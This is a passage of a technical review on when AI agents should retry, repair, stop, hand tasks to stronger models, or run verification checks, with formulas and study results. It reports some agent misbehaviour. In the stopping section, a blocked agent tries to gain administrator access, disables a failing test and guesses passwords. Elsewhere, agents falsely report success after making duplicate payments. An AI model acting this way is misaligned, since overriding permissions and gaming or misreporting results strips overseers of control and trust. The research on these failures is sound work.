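If the tool passes these checks, the cause may still be the model or the plan. Switching to a stronger model and a new plan together may solve the task, but it won't show which change mattered. Trying the stronger model with the old plan, or the new plan with the old model, can help separate the two, but one attempt at each is weak evidence because results vary between runs.

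A proposed cause should also predict other failures. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests an explanation by running the agent on new tasks to see whether the same error recurs. This distinguishes errors caused by a habit of the agent from those caused by the difficulty of one task.

Diagnosing the cause of a failure matters most when the response is a lasting change. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-delivery company's customer-service agent that learns from its own failures. Before any training, a separate model decides whether each failure came from the agent's model, its instructions, its tools or the software around it. Only failures of the agent's model become training examples, and the people responsible for the other parts fix the rest. Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The system also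 used reviewed evidence and carefully built corrections, so the improvement cannot be credited to diagnosis alone.

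## When is another attempt justified?

An agent that knows why it failed still has to decide whether and how to try again. It can start over with a new sample, repair the work it has, or repeat a tool call that returned an error. Evidence that justifies one of these options may not justify another.

| Type of attempt | In the login task | What justifies it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample | The agent sets its first fix aside and writes another from scratch | A reasonable chance of success, and a verifier that can recognise it | Accepting wrong work that passes |
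| Repair | The agent edits its fix in response to feedback | Enough doubt about the fix to outweigh the risk of breaking it | Damaging correct work |
| Repeated tool call | The agent sends the same request again | Evidence that the first request had no effect, or a way to make repetition harmless | Doing the same thing twice |

### How false positives limit fresh samples

Suppose each attempt at a hard task has a 5% chance of being correct, and the verifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. Out of 1,000 attempts, on average 50 are correct and the verifier passes 47.5 of them. It also passes 5% of the 950 wrong attempts, which is another 47.5. A passing answer is therefore right only half the time, however many attempts the agent makes. Extra attempts only make it more likely that something will pass. An agent that keeps sampling until something passes needs about 10.5 attempts on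 average.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed how this affects weak models. They tested models on two sets of short Python problems, using the original tests as the verifier and much larger sets of tests to determine which answers were correct. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

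Weaker models produced more of these false positives. If a weak model's passing answers are correct less often than a strong model's single attempts, the weak model cannot catch up by sampling more answers, even with unlimited computing. For this reason, several of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. This limit does not apply when a proof checker tests the answers, because proof checkers do not pass wrong proofs.

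### Why later passes are less reliable

A long run of failures suggests that the task is hard, and answers that pass the verifier are least reliable on hard tasks. Suppose the verifier is the same as before, and half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, while half are hard, with a 5% chance.

| Attempt on which an answer first passes | Chance that the answer is correct |
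|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 51% |

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, proved that this risk rises with the number of attempts needed, assuming that the verifier has a constant false positive rate and never rejects correct work. They also had people check mathematics solutions that a verifier had accepted. Of these solutions, 28% were wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight.

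A second automatic judge would have missed many of these errors. One language model marked only 24% of the solutions in the last group as wrong, and another marked 13%. Rao and colleagues were choosing solutions to train on, and they describe some false positives as lucky guesses, in which bad reasoning reaches the right answer. Lucky guesses would do less harm to a user who needs only the answer.

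### When to stop sampling

The threshold formula can be adapted to find the stopping point. Let p be the chance that the next attempt is correct, G the gain from accepting correct work, L the loss from accepting wrong work, and k the cost of the attempt. G and L are both measured against stopping with no answer. Another attempt is worth making when

p × sensitivity × G − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × L > k.

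If the verifier is the same, computing is free, and a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, another attempt is justified only if p is above 17%. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent therefore stops after two attempts. If a wrong answer does only as much harm as a correct one does good, p has to be above 5%, and the agent can keep sampling.

The estimates of p from repeated failures fit directly into this rule. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, p is 20% after three failures and 17% after four, just below the unrounded threshold of 17.4%, so the agent should stop after the fourth. With the prior based on DeepSWE-preview, where most tasks are either easy or nearly impossible, a single failure lowers p to 14% and the agent should stop at once. (This treats each rejection as a real failure, which is slightly pessimistic.)

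Stroebl and colleagues found similarly low limits in practice. They drew 200 samples per problem and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a penalty for a false positive, and nothing if no answer passed. With a penalty of 4, the best maximum number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. The best maximum varied a lot between models, and these models are far weaker than current ones, so the numbers are a poor guide for a new agent. The formula still applies, but a developer has to supply its inputs.

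### Spending attempts on other tasks

An agent with a queue of tasks has another reason to stop early: it could use the next attempt on a task it has not yet failed. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) studied a policy called Reset-and-Discard (ReD), in which the agent attempts each task once, removes the tasks that pass, and repeats the process with the rest. They proved that when task difficulty is unknown and varies, no other way of dividing the same budget of independent attempts solves more tasks on average. This also holds for an imperfect verifier if its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

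Meir and colleagues compared ReD with retrying each task until it passes, using stored runs of a coding agent on 266 real software issues. To solve 20% of the issues, ReD needed 536 attempts and retrying until success needed 13,044. Much of that gap comes from the choice of comparison, since few developers would let an agent make hundreds of attempts at one issue. A limit of five attempts per issue would avoid most of the wasted attempts.

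False positives still limit accuracy under ReD. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, a small Llama model got 87.0% right within the budget when the verifier was perfect. When the verifier accepted a quarter of wrong answers, both policies ended at 63.1%. The measure also does not penalize wrong answers that pass, so an agent should stop earlier than ReD would when such answers are harmful.

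### When a repair does more harm than good

A fresh sample leaves the first attempt intact, but a repair changes it and can break something that worked. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe a repair with two probabilities: α, the chance that it fixes wrong work, and β, the chance that it damages correct work. If b is the probability that the current work is correct, one more repair changes that probability by

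(1 − b) × α − b × β.

This is positive only when b is below α/(α + β). If α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, the agent should repair only while it thinks the work is less than 67% likely to be correct.

Whether a "fail" from the login judge justifies another attempt depends on how often the agent usually succeeds. If it succeeds 70% of the time, a rejected fix has a 23% chance of being correct, and a repair raises the chance of a correct fix by about 26 percentage points. If it succeeds 95% of the time, a rejected fix is still 70% likely to be correct, and a repair lowers that chance by 2 points on average.

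Repairing everything is worse. An agent that starts with 95% of its work correct would have 78% correct after one round of these repairs and 71% after two, eventually settling at 67%. The pass rate can rise while quality falls if the verifier becomes more likely to pass wrong work in later rounds.

Wu and colleagues built a stopping rule from this formula and tested it in a deliberately harsh setting based on school mathematics problems. The share of work that ended up correct was 60.6 percentage points higher than with five repairs every time, and the rule used 0.72 repairs on average. Such a large gain depends on how destructive the repairs were, and β was close to 0.94 in some of their measurements. To estimate α and β, the method needs up to 300 pairs of work from before and after a repair, with each version labelled correct or incorrect. Without reliable estimates, an agent can keep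 the old version unless the new one does clearly better in verification.

### Does feedback have to be about this failure?

When an agent succeeds after feedback, the feedback may not be the reason. A second try might have worked anyway, or the agent might have needed general advice that it could have received at the start. Aphale and Singh (2026) separated these explanations in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, using a simulated robot arm that had to lift and stack cubes.

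A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote programs to control the arm. The researchers collected 252 failed programs and allowed up to five retries after each, resetting the scene every time. In the main condition, rules classified the failure and selected a short piece of advice, such as an instruction to grasp an object before lifting it. The model then wrote a new program without access to the old one. Other conditions changed the advice or removed it.

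| What the model received before each retry | Failures recovered within five retries |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 68.3% |
| Advice chosen for this failure | 85.3% |
| Advice from other failures on the same task | 86.1% |
| The same fixed advice every time | 86.1% |
| Advice chosen for this failure, with the failed program to edit | 21.4% |

Advice helped, but matching it to the failure made no detectable difference. The results are consistent with matched advice being anywhere from 5 points better to 6 points worse than advice from other failures. Most of the benefit seems to have come from information about the task, which the model could have had from the start. When Aphale and Singh put the fixed advice and the instructions that came with it in the first prompt, first-attempt success on 700 new scenes rose from 19.3% to 36.9%.

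Editing the failed program did far worse than writing a new one, although the editing prompt also differed in other ways. In an earlier test, asking the model to write its own critique of the failure recovered 56.0% of cases, fewer than plain resampling did.

The feedback in this experiment was coarse, with only 14 types of failure. More specific feedback can help a great deal. In the earlier experiment on faulty tools, a correct description of the fault helped far more than ten extra rounds without one. The agent could not have known about the fault in advance, whereas anyone who knows how a robot arm works knows it must grasp a cube before lifting it.

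### Does a retry need new information?

In the robot experiment, the model recovered 68.3% of its failures by resampling, with no new information. This worked because the model writes a different program each time and some of those programs succeed. The result contradicts the common rule that agents should retry only if they have learned something new.

New information can also do harm. In one test, the arm had to grip a nut by the rim to fit it, but the standard advice was to grasp objects at the centre. The model recovered from 82.5% of its failures with that advice and 97.5% without it. Meir and colleagues found little benefit from telling a model that its last answer was wrong and showing it that answer. Given three rounds' worth of attempts at school mathematics problems, a small Llama model solved 98.3% with this information and 99.0% without it.

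A rule against retrying is right when the cause of a failure persists, as with a missing software package. A better rule is to retry when the result could plausibly differ, either because the agent's attempts vary or because the cause of the failure is gone. Switching to another model is one way to vary the attempts. The agent also needs a verifier good enough to recognise a success.

### Agents that continue after they should stop

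An agent sometimes keeps trying after its own record shows that it cannot succeed. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this by adding obstacles to otherwise solvable coding tasks. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in a folder it had no permission to change. By its fifth step, Gemini 3.5 Flash had tried to edit the folder and been refused, checked who owned it, and failed to change the permissions. Only a person with higher privileges could help. The agent kept trying to write to the folder, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

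For each obstacle, the researchers wrote rules defining what an agent had to observe to have enough evidence to stop. They tested eight model configurations with a limit of 80 steps. On tasks that needed outside help, 98.6% of runs collected enough evidence, after an average of 7.5 steps. The agents then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued until they hit the limit. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected, such as guessing a password, came after the agent had enough evidence. More evidence would not have helped these agents, because they did not act on the evidence they had.

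The two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit, while most runs of Kimi K2.5 did. Giving agents a tool for handing a task to a person, with instructions for using it, reduced the share of runs that reached the limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool, Chen and colleagues added a program that detected telling combinations of errors and prompted the agent to review what it could still do. On a separate set of tasks, this increased how often the agent asked for help in blocked runs, from 16.3% to 42.5%.

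The option to hand over a task also caused a few agents to give up too soon. In ten runs, agents handed over the task without changing any code, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. A stopping rule therefore has to distinguish temporary faults from lasting ones.

### Repeating a failed tool call

An agent can make that distinction from some error messages. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built a test environment of six simulated services, including billing and email, and specified the right response to each fault. The table covers the main faults.

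| What the agent sees | What happened to the request | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| "Temporarily unavailable" or "too many requests" | The service did not carry it out | Wait as long as the message says, then retry |
| The same "unavailable" error, however long the agent waits | The service did not carry it out | Stop and report the outage |
| An error showing that a field has a new name | The service did not carry it out | Correct the request, then send it |
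| A timeout partway through a batch | The service carried out half of it | Check, then send only the missing items |
| A timeout or a general server error | Unknown | Check before repeating anything |

Even safe retries need a limit because, as Jarmak points out, unrestricted retries add to a service's load just when its capacity has fallen. Random delays between retries help keep many agents from retrying at the same time.

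Retrying is dangerous in the case shown in the last row of the table. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the service charges the customer, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent gets a timeout, just as it would if the payment had never arrived. If a completed payment adds 10 units of value, a duplicate subtracts 30 and sending another request subtracts 2, the threshold is 0.8, so the agent should repeat the payment only if it is at least 80% sure that the first one failed.

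Checking the account first often shows whether another attempt is justified. When a lost confirmation was the only problem, the strongest models in Li's tests checked before retrying and made a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. The simulation in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* allowed one retry, and only after a check showed that the action had not happened. At the highest fault rate, this cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on a task that included sending a welcome message. In a separate comparison, checking without retrying did about as well as checking and then retrying, though the experiments were small.

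Li also proved that checking cannot always prevent a duplicate. For example, two payments might time out, one because it is lost for good and the other because it is delayed and will go through in an hour. For that hour, every check shows no payment in both cases. An agent that resends the lost payment within the hour will also resend the delayed one, and that customer will pay twice. Waiting solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When requests were still on their way, the strongest models made duplicates in 56% of runs.

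The reliable solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of repeating the action. The key reduces the loss from a needless retry to almost nothing, which lowers the threshold in the payment example from 0.8 to 0.2. When every service in Li's tests accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%.

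Every remaining duplicate came from an agent that left the key off its first request or changed it for the retry. The software that runs the agent can prevent both mistakes by creating the key itself and saving it before sending the request. Jarmak recommends this for crashes too, because a replacement agent can then find the unfinished request and repeat it with the same key. Developers should also check the service's records for duplicates, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they created one.

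## When should the task pass to a different model?

A stronger model may succeed at a task that a weaker one has repeatedly failed. But it usually costs more, may also fail, and can do worse when it takes over unfinished work than when it does the whole task itself.

### Comparing the two models

Let b be the current model's chance of finishing the task correctly, and r the cost of letting it finish. Let q be the other model's chance, and c the cost of handing the task over, including everything the other model will spend. If a correct result is worth V, carrying on has an expected value of bV − r and switching has one of qV − c. The agent should switch when

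b < q − (c − r)/V.

Money the current model has already spent makes no difference, because it is gone either way.

In *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini solved 55.6% of the 500 coding tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified at about 3 cents per task, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 70.4% at about 78 cents per task. If a solved task is worth $10, the agent should switch to Gemini when GPT-5 mini's chance of success is below about 63%. If a solved task is worth $2, the threshold falls to about 33%.

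This calculation uses Gemini's average success rate, but models often fail on the same tasks. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) notes that switching models can rescue a task, ruin one that the first model would have solved, or change nothing. Shaikh gave 257 short Python problems to a small Qwen model, which solved 160, and a larger one, which solved 208. The larger model solved 54 of the 97 problems that the small model failed, and failed six of the 160 that the small model solved.

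Switching to the larger model therefore fixes 56% of the small model's wrong work and spoils 4% of its correct work. Even when the small model is certain to fail, the larger model has only a 56% chance of success, well below its average of 81%. A router that predicts only the small model's failures would also pay for the larger model on the 43 problems that neither could solve. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026), models' stated confidence predicted whether a single attempt would succeed, but not which more expensive way of working with other models would be worth the extra cost.

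### Letting the cheap model start

The description of a bug may not show whether the fix is a one-line correction or a change to several modules, so a router that uses only the description has to choose a model without that information. SWE-Router first runs a cheap model for one to four turns, so that the choice can also be based on which files the model opened and which tests failed.

A small language model, trained on runs with known outcomes, then reads this partial trajectory and estimates the cheap model's chance of success. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the cheap model continues. Otherwise, the strong model starts again from the original description. The version Son and colleagues tested uses the same chance of success for the strong model on every task.

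The table compares SWE-Router with the best router that used only the description. The scores summarise the trade-off between cost and tasks solved across all thresholds. A router that solved as many tasks as the strong model at the cheap model's cost would score 1.

| Cheap model and test set | Description only | SWE-Router |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, SWE-Bench-Verified | 0.57 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
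| DeepSeek-V3.2, SWE-Bench-Verified | 0.63 | 0.72 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini, SWE-Smith | 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, SWE-Smith | 0.56 | 0.55 to 0.57 |

SWE-Router's gains on SWE-Bench-Verified come from only 100 tasks, and its scorer had trained on the benchmark's other 400. On SWE-Smith, where the test tasks came from different code repositories than the training tasks, SWE-Router did worse than the best alternative for one pair of models and about as well for the other.

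The source of the gains is also unclear. On SWE-Bench-Verified, the scorer had a 59% to 62% chance of ranking a successful run above a failed one after seeing a few turns, and a 61% to 62% chance with the description alone.

### Why more information can mislead

Son and colleagues prove that seeing the partial trajectory can never hurt an ideal decision-maker. Anyone with correct probabilities may gain from the new information, and can otherwise ignore it and choose as before.

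Suppose half of all tasks are simple and half are complex. The cheap model solves 90% of the simple tasks and 10% of the complex ones. The strong model solves 80% of both, but its extra cost is worth 20 points of success, so its net value is 60. A router that cannot tell the tasks apart should always choose the strong model, because the cheap one averages only 50. If the router can tell them apart, it can send simple tasks to the cheap model for a value of 90 and complex tasks to the strong model for 60, which averages 75.

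Suppose the scorer mistakes every complex task for a simple one. The router then keeps everything on the cheap model and gets 50, which is less than it would get with no information. The theorem does not cover this case, because it holds only when the probabilities are right. It also leaves out the cost of the cheap model's first few turns.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a very small model reported a confidence of 1.0 but failed nearly half the time. No confidence threshold below 1 would trigger a handover. A different training method lowered the model's average confidence to about 0.3, but its accuracy was about 58%, so a router that treated confidence as the probability of success would hand over tasks too often.

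Training labels can introduce similar errors. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the example of a small model that solves a task 60% of the time and a medium one that solves it 90% of the time. If the operator wants a success rate of at least 85%, only the medium model is adequate. But if each model tries the task only once, there is a 60% chance that the small one succeeds and the router is trained on a label that wrongly marks it as adequate. Running each model several times on the same task reduces this error.

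### What the second model inherits

SWE-Router's strong model starts from scratch, but many coding tools let a user change models mid-task and pass everything so far to the new one. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) compared the options in 58,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, using two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The switch from the cheap model to the strong one came at one of seven fixed points, from very early in a typical run to halfway through. In three of the conditions below, the strong model kept the files the cheap model had edited. For the restart, the researchers added the cost of the cheap model's abandoned work to that of a separate run by the strong model.

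| | Claude: solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: solved | GPT: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Strong model continues with the full trajectory | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Strong model continues from the cheap model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Strong model continues with the edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
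| Strong model restarts | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

For the Claude pair, restarting was cheaper and more successful than continuing with the full trajectory. For the GPT pair, restarting cost 15 cents more per task but solved 16 more tasks in every 100, which works out to about 93 cents for each extra task solved.

Much of the cost of continuing came from the long trajectory, which the strong model reprocessed at every step. Each step by Opus cost 2.2 times as much with the full trajectory as with a summary. The lower success rate suggests that the cheap model's reasoning also misled the strong one. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised its success rate by only about one point.

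The effect reverses when a strong model starts the task and a weaker one finishes it. Haiku solved 65.6% of tasks when it was given Opus's full trajectory, but 60.9% when it was given only the edited files, so a weaker model can apparently use a stronger one's reasoning.

Some products keep a cheaper model running the task and let it call a stronger one for advice. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy*, the stronger model writes a short plan, typically 400 to 700 tokens, and the cheaper one carries it out. Anthropic suggests calling the stronger model before committing to an approach, when an error keeps recurring, or before declaring a task complete.

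Restarting is not always better. Ganz and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user revealed the requirements one at a time. When Opus took over partway, it closed 86% of the gap between the two models, because neither model could have solved the task before the last requirement arrived. In web research, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 96% of the gap by continuing, although a restart would still have been cheaper.

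### How the handoff changes the threshold

The table uses the published averages to show how likely the cheap model must be to fail before the agent should make each kind of handoff. In the switching rule, q is now the success rate after the handoff, and c − r is the extra cost compared with letting the cheap model finish.

| What the strong model does | Claude, solved task worth $10 | Claude, worth $2 | GPT, worth $10 | GPT, worth $2 |
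|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues with the full trajectory | 43% | 91% | 36% | 48% |
| Continues from a summary | 32% | 46% | 33% | 42% |
| Continues with the edited files only | 32% | 48% | 25% | 42% |
| Restarts | 26% | 46% | 21% | 39% |

With the Claude models and tasks worth $2, an agent that hands the full trajectory to the new model should wait until failure is almost certain, while one that restarts the task should switch when failure is a little less likely than success.

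These thresholds are probably too low for a real router. The researchers switched models at fixed points, whether or not the cheap model was performing poorly. A router would switch mainly on harder tasks, where the strong model is also less likely to succeed. The results also come from one run per task in each condition, and the costs depend on current prices.

### Waiting for evidence without losing the chance of rescue

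Signs of failure such as loops and stalled progress take time to appear, so an agent that waits can better estimate the cheap model's chance of success. If the strong model will restart from a clean copy, the only downside of waiting is the cheap model's extra work. If the strong model has to continue from the current state, waiting can also reduce its chance of success. In the runs where Opus inherited Haiku's full trajectory, it closed 57% of the gap between the models after early switches and 39% after later ones.

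Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-SWITCH*, simulated the problem with an agent that has ten steps and needs eight correct ones. After three mistakes, no model can rescue the task. Their method calculates a score after each step:

score = P(the strong model can solve the task) × P(the warning signs have passed the switching point).

The second probability is calculated on the assumption that the strong model can solve the task, and it depends on a running total of warning signs, such as repeated or invalid actions. When the score reaches a cut-off, the strong model takes over for the rest of the run. The score can never exceed the first probability, so if the strong model has a 15% chance of solving the task and the cut-off is 20%, the agent never switches, however badly the run is going.

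Lei and Huang ran both the cheap and the strong model on each training task to estimate when to switch from the first to the second. When only the strong model succeeded, another language model read both runs and marked the point where the cheap model was clearly failing but rescue still looked possible. When both succeeded, the runs showed only that the cheap model hadn't needed a switch.

In the simulation, TACIT-SWITCH succeeded on 73.5% of tasks, compared with 66.1% for a router that checked once at a fixed point and 62.4% for one that chose a model before the task started, both at nearly the same cost as TACIT-SWITCH. The researchers also tested it on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. Working alone, the cheap model solved 17 of 134 tasks and the strong model solved 68. TACIT-SWITCH solved 61 at 72% of the strong model's cost, while a router modelled on SWE-Router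 solved 48 at 89%. On a set of 67 data-analysis tasks, TACIT-SWITCH solved four more than the same kind of router, but that difference could have been chance.

The score may overstate the strong model's chance of success, because the first probability comes from runs in which that model started fresh. In use, it continues from whatever the cheap model has already done.

Shaikh's method, Bayesian self-escalation, updates a model's estimated chance of success after every token, so the model can hand over the task while it is still writing an answer. The simplest version applies the switching rule at each step, with r as the cost of the tokens still to come. In Shaikh's simulation, the small model started with a 60% chance of success, and the rule's first threshold was 83%. The small model handed over 62% of tasks after one token.

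That rule compares switching now with never switching, so it leaves out the option of waiting for another token. Shaikh found the best rule by working backwards from the last token. Before the last token, this rule hands the task over only when the estimated chance of success falls to a threshold between 2% and 8%. At the last token there is nothing more to learn, and the threshold jumps to 75%. This rule reached 96.0% accuracy while handing over 40% of tasks, compared with 93.4% accuracy and 68% of tasks handed over for the simpler rule.

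Waiting this long to switch makes sense in Shaikh's simulation because the larger model has a 90% chance of success however late it takes over. In Lei and Huang's simulation, where mistakes reduce the chance of rescuing a task, waiting as long would cause tasks to fail.

Counting repeated behaviour is a simpler way to time a switch. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) describes an agent that gives a language model control for two steps when it detects a loop, then takes control back. On 60 tasks, switching after two repetitions solved as many as switching after one, with 17% fewer requests to the language model. Waiting for a third solved fewer tasks and used more requests. *ReDAct* (2026) also switches temporarily, but hands over a single action whenever the small model's uncertainty about it is too high.

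### Where the estimate comes from

All these rules need an estimate of the current model's chance of success, and Shaikh's results show that the quality of this estimate matters a great deal. The small Qwen model solved 62% of the Python problems, so a program that always predicted 62% would be right on average, and therefore perfectly calibrated, but would never distinguish a success from a failure. Shaikh recommends judging estimates by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), which also penalises estimates that ignore useful evidence.

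On the Python problems, Shaikh estimated the chance of success from the model's uncertainty about each token. The estimate ranked a success above a failure 51% of the time near the start of an answer and 76% of the time at the end. Individual tokens in the middle of an answer helped little, because some wrong answers looked as confident as right ones. Switching partway through still reached about 75% accuracy, with slightly fewer tokens than the small model used alone. Waiting for complete answers before switching took 41% more. These figures count a token from the larger model the same as one from the smaller, so they understate the compute that switching takes.

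One alternative is to tell the model to hand over the task when it is unsure. *Multi-Head Latent Control* (Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with using a small trained network that reads the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. Qwen3.5-9B could hand over to a stronger 27B model from the same family. The two tests were locating items in screenshots (ScreenSpot-Pro) and answering difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro).

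| | ScreenSpot-Pro | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 47% | 71% |
| Instruction to hand over when unsure | 47% | 70% |
| Trained network decides | 64% | 78% |
| Strong model alone | 65% | 80% |

Working alone, the cheap model got 53% of 1,581 screenshot tasks and 29% of 1,000 questions wrong. With the instruction, it handed over only 4 of the tasks (0.25%) and 28 of the questions (2.8%). The trained network recovered most of the strong model's advantage and cut spending on that model by 40% for the tasks and 61% for the questions. The researchers treated the cheap model as free because it ran locally. They tested the instruction with only one pair of models, so another model or a different wording might produce more handovers.

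A signal also has to be trained for the way the agent will use it. When Ghasemabadi and colleagues applied a network trained on complete answers after only the first 200 tokens, the average score across six benchmarks fell from 0.65 to 0.59 for one pair of models. Training a new network on 200-token openings brought the score back to 0.65. The method also needs access to hidden states, which commercial services rarely provide, so users of those services have to rely on visible signs such as repeated actions and failed tests.

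## When is a check worth its cost?

An agent deciding whether to retry or switch models relies on an estimate of whether its current work is right. A check, such as another test or a judge's verdict, can improve that estimate. But checks take time and money, and an agent that follows a wrong verdict may throw away good work.

### What a verdict is worth

Suppose the agent has finished its login fix. It can submit the fix, decline to submit anything, or ask the same judge as before for a verdict before deciding. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Submitting a correct fix gains 10, submitting a wrong one loses 10, declining gains 0, and asking for a verdict subtracts 0.5 from the result.

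If 70% of the agent's fixes are correct, submitting without a check is worth 4 on average. If the agent pays for the check and submits only what passes, the expected value is

0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.2.

The check improves results only when the judge rejects a fix. The judge rejects 31% of fixes, and only 23% of the rejected fixes are correct, so submitting one would lose 5.5 on average. Not submitting them saves 1.7 per task, which is more than the check costs.

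If 95% of the fixes are correct, submitting without a check is worth 9, and obeying the judge lowers this to 7.95. A fix that this judge rejects still has a 70% chance of being correct, so the agent should submit it anyway. Since the agent should submit whatever the verdict, the 0.5 spent on the check gains it nothing. The review *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* applies the same principle to medicine, noting that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence how the patient is managed.

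If b is the probability that the work is correct and k is the cost of the check, checking and obeying the verdict beats submitting unchecked when

(1 − b) × specificity × L − b × (1 − sensitivity) × G > k.

The first term is the loss avoided on wrong work, and the second is the gain given up on correct work.

| Chance that the fix is correct | Submit unchecked | Check and obey the verdict | Best choice |
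|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −6.0 | −0.3 | Decline |
| 50% | 0.0 | 3.0 | Check |
| 70% | 4.0 | 5.2 | Check |
| 80% | 6.0 | 6.3 | Check |
| 95% | 9.0 | 7.95 | Submit unchecked |

The check is worth doing only when the fix has between about a 23% and an 83% chance of being correct. These limits correspond to Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds for doctors. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* calls the lower one the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold.

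A better judge would widen this range, but only up to a point. When 95% of fixes are correct, even a perfect judge would save 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per task, which is exactly the cost of the check. Higher stakes make more difference. If a wrong fix loses more than about 36 instead of 10, the original judge is worth following even when 95% of fixes are correct.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested a check on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. After each task, the agent's own model read at most the last eight messages, without access to the database, and decided whether the task was complete. The check rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones, and cost less than one cent per task.

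Zhang and colleagues value a check by the wrong results it keeps from being accepted, but they count a correct result as a success even if the verifier rejected it. If we count rejected correct results as losses and ignore the fraction of a cent the check costs, obeying the verifier is worthwhile when the harm from accepting a wrong result is more than 16/83, or about a fifth, of the value of a correct one. Only 40% of the results were correct, which made the check easy to justify. If the agent succeeded 95% of the time and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, the harm would have to be more than five times the value of a correct result. Those error rates may not hold on other tasks, since the verifier rejected 7 of 17 correct results in a small trial on airline tasks.

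### The harm from obeying a wrong rejection

Rejected work often goes back to the agent for revision, so a mistaken rejection can lead the agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked what happened after every rejection on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of them. Three reviewers each judged all 100 solutions, and Gemini revised each rejected solution once.

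| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver's own model | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The solver's own model caught the most errors but also rejected 18 of the correct answers (35%). These rejections did little damage only because the solver kept its answer in 15 of the 18 cases. It changed the other three answers, and all three became wrong. If all 18 had become wrong, accuracy would have fallen to 43%, below the 52% without any review. That is a worst case, because the solver may have kept those 15 answers after working through the problem again and reaching the same result.

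The gain with gpt-oss-20b as reviewer is probably too large to be due to chance, but 100 problems are too few to show that it improved final accuracy more than the solver's own model did. The weakest reviewer changed no answers but doubled token use.

Other agents give up correct work more readily. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), five models had false reversal rates of 9% to 28% when reviewing code changes. Adding a step that had the model treat the decision as a bet cut these rates to 0.23% or less. On a separate set of 20 tasks, the step also raised the share of work that passed after review for four of the five models. This second result matters because a model that never changed anything would also have a low false reversal rate.

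Correctly rejecting a solution can also be worth little if the agent can't fix it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that checked their own work on command-line tasks. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time. But the checks caught only 61% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired about half of those, so checking fixed roughly 30% of the wrong work. An agent that can decline to submit its work also benefits from detecting errors it cannot repair.

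### When in a run to check

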